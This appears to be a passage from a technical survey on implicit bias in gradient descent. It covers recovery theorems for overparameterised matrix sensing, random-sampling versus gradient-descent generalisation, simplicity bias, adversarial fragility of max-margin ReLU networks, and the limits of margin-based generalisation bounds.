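Suppose that the true matrix X* is n × n, positive semidefinite and of rank r, and that we know m measurements ⟨A_i, X*⟩. The measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property of order q with constant δ if every matrix Z of rank at most q obeys

(1 − δ) ‖Z‖² ≤ (1/m) [⟨A_1, Z⟩² + … + ⟨A_m, Z⟩²] ≤ (1 + δ) ‖Z‖²,

where ‖Z‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Z. If the A_i have independent Gaussian entries, the property holds with high probability once m is of order nq/δ².

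If two matrices of rank r or less fit the same measurements, their difference has rank at most 2r, and all its measurements are zero. If the order is 2r and δ is below 1, the left-hand inequality implies that the difference is zero, so X* is the only fit of rank r or less. But when there are fewer measurements than free entries, infinitely many matrices of higher rank can also fit, some of them arbitrarily far from X*, so recovery still depends on which fit training selects.

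Matrix completion never has this property while an entry is unknown, because a matrix with a single 1 in an unknown position has rank 1 but all its measurements are zero. The recovery theorems below therefore don't apply to the 4 × 4 counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. When the property holds with a small enough δ, X* has both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite fits, so the two criteria don't conflict as they do in that counterexample.

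### Recovery from a small start

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) proved recovery for X = UUᵀ in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, where U is a full n × n matrix trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. Their theorem starts U at α times an orthonormal matrix, and in this section α is the scale of the initial U.

The gradient contains the matrix

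(1/m) [⟨A_1, X − X*⟩ A_1 + … + ⟨A_m, X − X*⟩ A_m].

If X − X* has low rank, the restricted isometry property makes this expression behave like X − X* itself. So as long as X stays close to low rank, training on a few measurements follows nearly the same path as training with every entry known. The true directions grow quickly. The approximation error makes the other directions grow too, but slowly. With a small initialisation, these are still small when the true directions reach full size, just as a small initialisation separates leading from weaker eigenvectors in Greedy Low-Rank Learning.

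Suppose the largest eigenvalue of X* is 1 and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 1/κ. The theorem requires the property of order 4r, with δ at most of order 1/(κ³ √r log² n). Gaussian measurements satisfy this once m is of order κ⁶r²n, up to logarithmic factors. The step size η must be at most of order δ, and α at most of order min(1/n, δ√r κ). The squared error ‖X − X*‖² is then at most of order α√n/κ² from about step κ log(n/α)/η until about step 1/(η√(nκα)). This squared error is also the expected squared prediction error on a new Gaussian measurement. If we ignore constants, n = 100, κ = 1 and α = 10⁻¹⁰ give a bound of 10⁻⁹ between steps 28/η and 10,000/η.

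The size of the initialisation also mattered in simulations. With a true matrix of rank 5 and 25n measurements, training from α = 1 brought the relative training error below 10⁻⁴, but the relative error in the recovered matrix stayed around 0.1. Li and colleagues also trained X directly, projecting it onto the positive semidefinite matrices after each step. For a true matrix of rank 1, this method did much worse than training U on the same measurements.

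Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, extended the result to Gaussian starting weights and U with any number of columns k ≥ r. They need the property only up to order 2r + 1, with δ of order 1/(κ²√r), which takes about κ⁴r²n Gaussian measurements regardless of k. A stronger form of the 2017 theorem required δ to shrink with α, so smaller starting weights required more measurements. The 2021 theorem removes this requirement. As α shrinks, its error bound falls like α^(21/16), while the number of steps grows only like log(1/α).

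However, the theorem requires a very small start. Ignoring constants, with n = 200, k = 20 and a largest eigenvalue of 1, α must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, and below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ if the largest is twice the smallest. Much larger values were enough in experiments. With n = 200, r = 5, k = 180, 10,000 measurements and a start at α = 10⁻³, the training and test errors fell together at first. Later the training error kept falling towards zero, but the test error did not. With α = 0.5, in the lazy regime, the training loss fell to machine precision, while the test error barely changed.

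### How later theorems change the requirements

For a rectangular n_1 × n_2 matrix, the model is a product VWᵀ of two separate factors. Gradient flow conserves VᵀV − WᵀW, but gradient descent with finite steps does not. Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023), in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization*, observed that during matrix sensing this difference first grows and then settles at a small value. By bounding it, they proved that gradient descent started from small Gaussian weights recovers the matrix at any width, without a penalty to keep the factors balanced. The error is at most of order α^(3/5).

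Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, gave rates for noisy measurements. They add the penalty ‖VᵀV − WᵀW‖²/8 and start close to balanced factors of the true matrix. After t steps, the largest singular value of the error is at most of order

1/(ηt + 1/σ_r) or κσ√((n_1 + n_2)/m), whichever is larger,

where σ_r is the smallest nonzero singular value of the true matrix and σ is the size of the noise. The 1/t rate is tight for some starts even with unlimited data. Because training begins near the answer, this theorem describes how fast and how accurately training finishes, and leaves open how it gets there from a random start.

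Spectral initialisation reduces the number of measurements needed. It computes the matrix (1/m) Σ y_i A_i, where y_i is the i-th measurement, and builds the initial U from its r leading eigenvectors. Stöger and Zhu (2024), in *Non-convex matrix sensing*, proved recovery from this starting point with a number of Gaussian measurements proportional to r instead of r². Their U has exactly r columns, so the method requires knowing the rank in advance. The table gives the orders of magnitude for measurements without noise.

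| Start | Columns in each factor | Gaussian measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Small and random, positive semidefinite matrix | any k ≥ r | κ⁴ r² n |
| Small and random, rectangular matrix | any k ≥ r | κ⁶ r² (n_1 + n_2) |
| Near the target, rectangular matrix, balancing penalty | k ≥ r | κ² k² (n_1 + n_2) |
| Spectral, positive semidefinite matrix | r | κ² r n |

Nuclear-norm minimisation needs only about rn measurements. The 2026 condition depends less on κ than the 2023 one, but it grows with the chosen width. For r = 5 and k = 50, again ignoring constants, it requires more measurements than the 2023 condition at κ = 2 and fewer at κ = 4. *Scaled Gradient Descent for Ill-Conditioned Low-Rank Matrix Recovery with Optimal Sampling Complexity* (2026) proves that, with rescaled gradients, a number of measurements linear in r is enough for rectangular matrices as well. That proof also relies on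 a spectral initialisation, and the paper leaves small random initialisations to future work.

Extra width also slows plain gradient descent, as described in the section on weight normalisation. Symmetric factors converge exponentially when they have exactly r columns, according to *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (2023).

When measurements are noisy, the goal is no longer to fit them exactly. In *A High-Dimensional Statistical Theory for Convex and Nonconvex Matrix Sensing*, Agterberg and Vidal (2025) compared two estimators for Gaussian measurements and noise. The first is any local minimum of the factorised squared loss with the correct rank, and the second minimises the squared loss plus a nuclear-norm penalty. The first behaves like keeping the r largest singular values of a noisy copy of the matrix, and the second like subtracting a constant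 from all of them and setting any negative results to zero. For example, if the noisy singular values are 10, 8 and 1, the first estimator with rank 2 gives 10, 8 and 0, while the second with a constant of 2 gives 8, 6 and 0. The penalty removes noise but also shrinks the signal, and they proved that the factorised estimator has the smaller mean squared error. So when the true matrix has low rank, a bias towards low rank can give better predictions than a bias towards small nuclear norm.

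Some noisy problems have global minima that fit the noise, but training from small initial values can avoid them. *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) describes a 2023 theorem of this kind by Ma and Fattahi, which uses the sum of absolute errors instead of the squared loss.

### Drawing weights at random until they fit

The volume hypothesis is that most weight settings that fit the training data also predict well on new data, so any reasonable way of finding a fit would work. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) tested this on matrix factorisation in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. They used Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the training loss falls below a threshold. They measured prediction error only on measurement directions orthogonal to the training measurements, because all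 exact fits give the same predictions on linear combinations of the training measurements.

Their first theorem assumes that the layers have independent random weights, scaled so that the product keeps its size as the hidden width k grows. The activation must satisfy φ(−z) = −φ(z), as the identity and tanh do. For a fixed threshold, as k grows, the probability that an accepted draw predicts well tends to the probability for a draw made without using the data. With Gaussian weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order 1/√k.

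In a depth-two network with no nonlinearity, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers. Measurements of such a matrix in orthogonal directions are independent, so accepting only the draws that fit the training measurements gives no information about measurements orthogonal to them. Gradient descent from small weights does recover a low-rank matrix in this model, by the 2023 theorem for rectangular matrices. Alexander and colleagues therefore have a case in which Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent.

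Depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem assumes a linear network, a true matrix of rank 1 and norm 1, and measurements that satisfy the restricted isometry property of order 2. Each draw of Gaussian weights is rescaled so that the product has norm 1. Under these assumptions, the probability that an accepted draw has a prediction error above a constant times the training threshold is at most of order 1/depth. Depth helps because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1. For 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, each extra factor typically halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger, so the ratio is around 1/1,000 after ten factors. Most random draws therefore have nearly the right rank, and the measurements are enough to pick out the right matrix among them.

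In the experiments, the true matrix was 5 × 5 with rank 1 and norm 1, and 15 random measurements were available. Each result is the median of eight trials.

| | Width experiment | Depth experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | width, at depth 2 | depth up to 10, at width 5 |
| Draws per trial | 10⁸ | 10⁹ |
| Training-loss threshold | 0.02 | 0.0035 |
| Guess and Check | worsened to the level of chance | improved towards gradient descent |
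| Gradient descent | good at all widths | good at all depths |

Doing better than chance is a low standard in the width experiment. With the experiment's scaling, a random Gaussian draw has an expected squared error of about 0.24 per new measurement, while always predicting zero gives about 0.04.

The theorems do not fully rule out the volume hypothesis, even in this model. The first keeps the threshold fixed as the width grows, so at any given width a much stricter threshold might still give good predictions. The constants in the second depend on the width, so the two theorems do not determine what happens when width and depth are both large. The theorems do show that low rank can come from the architecture as well as from gradient descent.

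### Targets that do not match the bias

A bias towards low rank can also be too strong. When Alexander and colleagues repeated the depth experiment with a true matrix of rank 2 and 22 measurements, gradient descent predicted less well at larger depths. It found matrices with a lower effective rank than the true one, because there were too few measurements to rule them out and greater depth strengthened the bias towards them.

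In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for similar mismatches in ordinary networks. They replaced the ReLU with an activation function made of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An outer loop tuned the function's shape so that networks trained from fresh random weights would predict held-out data well. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output varies along straight lines between training examples.

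On standard image classification datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tuned activations hardly improved on ReLU, and those that started as a ReLU ended close to a smooth version of it. When the same networks were trained with squared loss to output the class as a number, accuracy with ReLU was lower, the tuned activations clearly improved it, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, and tuning the activations removed this difference. The best level of complexity differed between datasets.

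These results are correlations between complexity and accuracy. Changing the activation function affects both the functions that random weights tend to produce and the path of training, so the experiments don't isolate the bias of gradient descent. They do show that a preference for simple functions helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

A simple feature can also be misleading. Shah and co-authors (2020) built datasets in which a simple feature and more complicated ones each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks relied only on the simple feature, so they failed when it no longer predicted the label.

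The diagonal network provides a small example of this failure. Suppose every training input has the form (t, 2t), with target 2t. Either entry alone determines the target, and a fit must satisfy b1 + 2 b2 = 2. From α = 0.01, training ends at (0.010, 0.995), so the network relies almost entirely on the second entry, because that entry is larger. If the second entry is always zero in new data and the first keeps its old relation to the target, the input (1, 0) should give 2, but the network outputs 0.01. The training data can't be used to determine which entry will remain reliable.

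### Accurate classifiers that small changes can fool

High accuracy on new data does not guarantee stability under deliberate changes to an input. Take k orthogonal training inputs of length 1, half with label +1 and half with label −1. Let v be the sum of the positive inputs and u the sum of the negative ones. Among two-layer ReLU networks without biases, the largest margin relative to the size of the weights belongs to

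f(x) = max(0, v·x) − max(0, u·x),

which outputs 1 or −1 correctly on every training input. Now move a positive input by −c(v − u). The first term falls from 1 to 1 − ck/2 and the second rises from 0 to ck/2, so the output becomes 1 − ck. It changes sign once c exceeds 1/k. Since v − u has length √k, the input has then moved a distance of only 1/√k. With 100 examples this is 0.1, although the training inputs are 1.41 apart. The same shift fools the network on every positive example, and the opposite shift fools it on every negative one.

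In 10,000 dimensions, a random shift of the same length typically changes v·x by only about 0.007, so ordinary test data would not reveal the weakness.

A more robust network exists. It uses one neuron with a bias for each example:

f(x) = y_1 max(0, x_1·x − ½) + … + y_k max(0, x_k·x − ½).

If we move x_i by less than ½, its own neuron stays active and all the others stay at zero, so the label cannot change. However, this network's weights are larger relative to its margin, so training favours the fragile network. For networks without biases on these data, a shift slightly longer than 2/√k changes the label at every KKT point, so the network is fragile even if training does not find the largest margin.

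Frei and co-authors (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained on inputs that form k nearly orthogonal clusters. They proved that the implicit bias of gradient flow leads to networks that classify new points from the clusters correctly, but that a perturbation of about 1/√k times the length of an input can make these networks misclassify it. Other two-layer ReLU networks withstand perturbations as large as a fixed fraction of that length.

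### What norm and margin bounds add

A generalisation bound limits the error on new data using quantities that we can measure on the training set. For a linear classifier with weights of length 1, inputs of length at most R and a margin level γ chosen in advance, a standard bound holds with 95% probability over the draw of n independent examples. The error rate on new inputs is at most

(share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2R/(γ√n) + √(3/(2n)).

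The bound does not depend on the number of weights. Together with the theorem that gradient descent finds the largest margin, it can explain why a model with far more weights than examples predicts well. The bound also allows a few examples to have small margins. Vardi reports a proof by Shamir that gradient descent reaches a large enough margin on enough of the examples long before its direction converges. Because that convergence is logarithmically slow, the model can predict well long before it is complete.

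With R = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and no example below the margin, the bound on the true error is 21%. With γ = 0.01, it exceeds 100% and so rules out no error rate. Reducing the middle term to 1% at γ = 0.1 would take four million examples. The true error may be far lower in all these cases, but the bound does not guarantee it.

Selecting the solution with the smallest norm also does not guarantee that its norm is small. For two-layer ReLU networks, the comparable bounds are of order BR/(γ√n), where B is the total of |a_j|‖w_j‖. If the n inputs are orthonormal and half the labels are 1 and half are −1, every network that outputs the correct labels has B of at least √(2n). With R = γ = 1, the ratio is then at least √2 for every n. It should not shrink as n grows, because the labels could be random.

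A useful bound for a large network must therefore differ between training on real labels and training on random ones. The CIFAR10 network in the first section fitted both kinds of label perfectly, but after training on random labels it did no better on new images than guessing among ten classes. A bound based only on the architecture and the training accuracy would have to allow an error of about 90% in both cases. Norms and margins can differ between the two trained networks, so a bound that uses them could explain the gap, but only if it is below the 90% error of guessing. Vardi considers it unclear how tight the known margin bounds for neural networks are, and whether they could account for the amounts of data used in practice.

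### Extrapolating to large networks

In matrix sensing, a single theorem covers the data, the training method and the error on new measurements. No comparable result exists for large networks, where theorems about which solution training selects usually guarantee only a KKT point, and only after training has reached a low loss. Researchers often attribute double descent to implicit bias. In double descent, test error falls again as a network grows beyond the size needed to fit its training data. This pattern is consistent with a bias towards simple functions, but it does not show which measure of simplicity training minimises, or whether gradient descent or the architecture is responsible.

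Experiments comparing gradient descent with Guess and Check, which draws networks at random, have not settled whether the selected solution explains accuracy on new data. According to Alexander and colleagues, experiments by Chiang and co-authors found that Guess and Check predicted about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks got wider. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that work. In their experiments, gradient descent did better, most clearly in wide networks, and extra width helped gradient descent but not Guess and Check.
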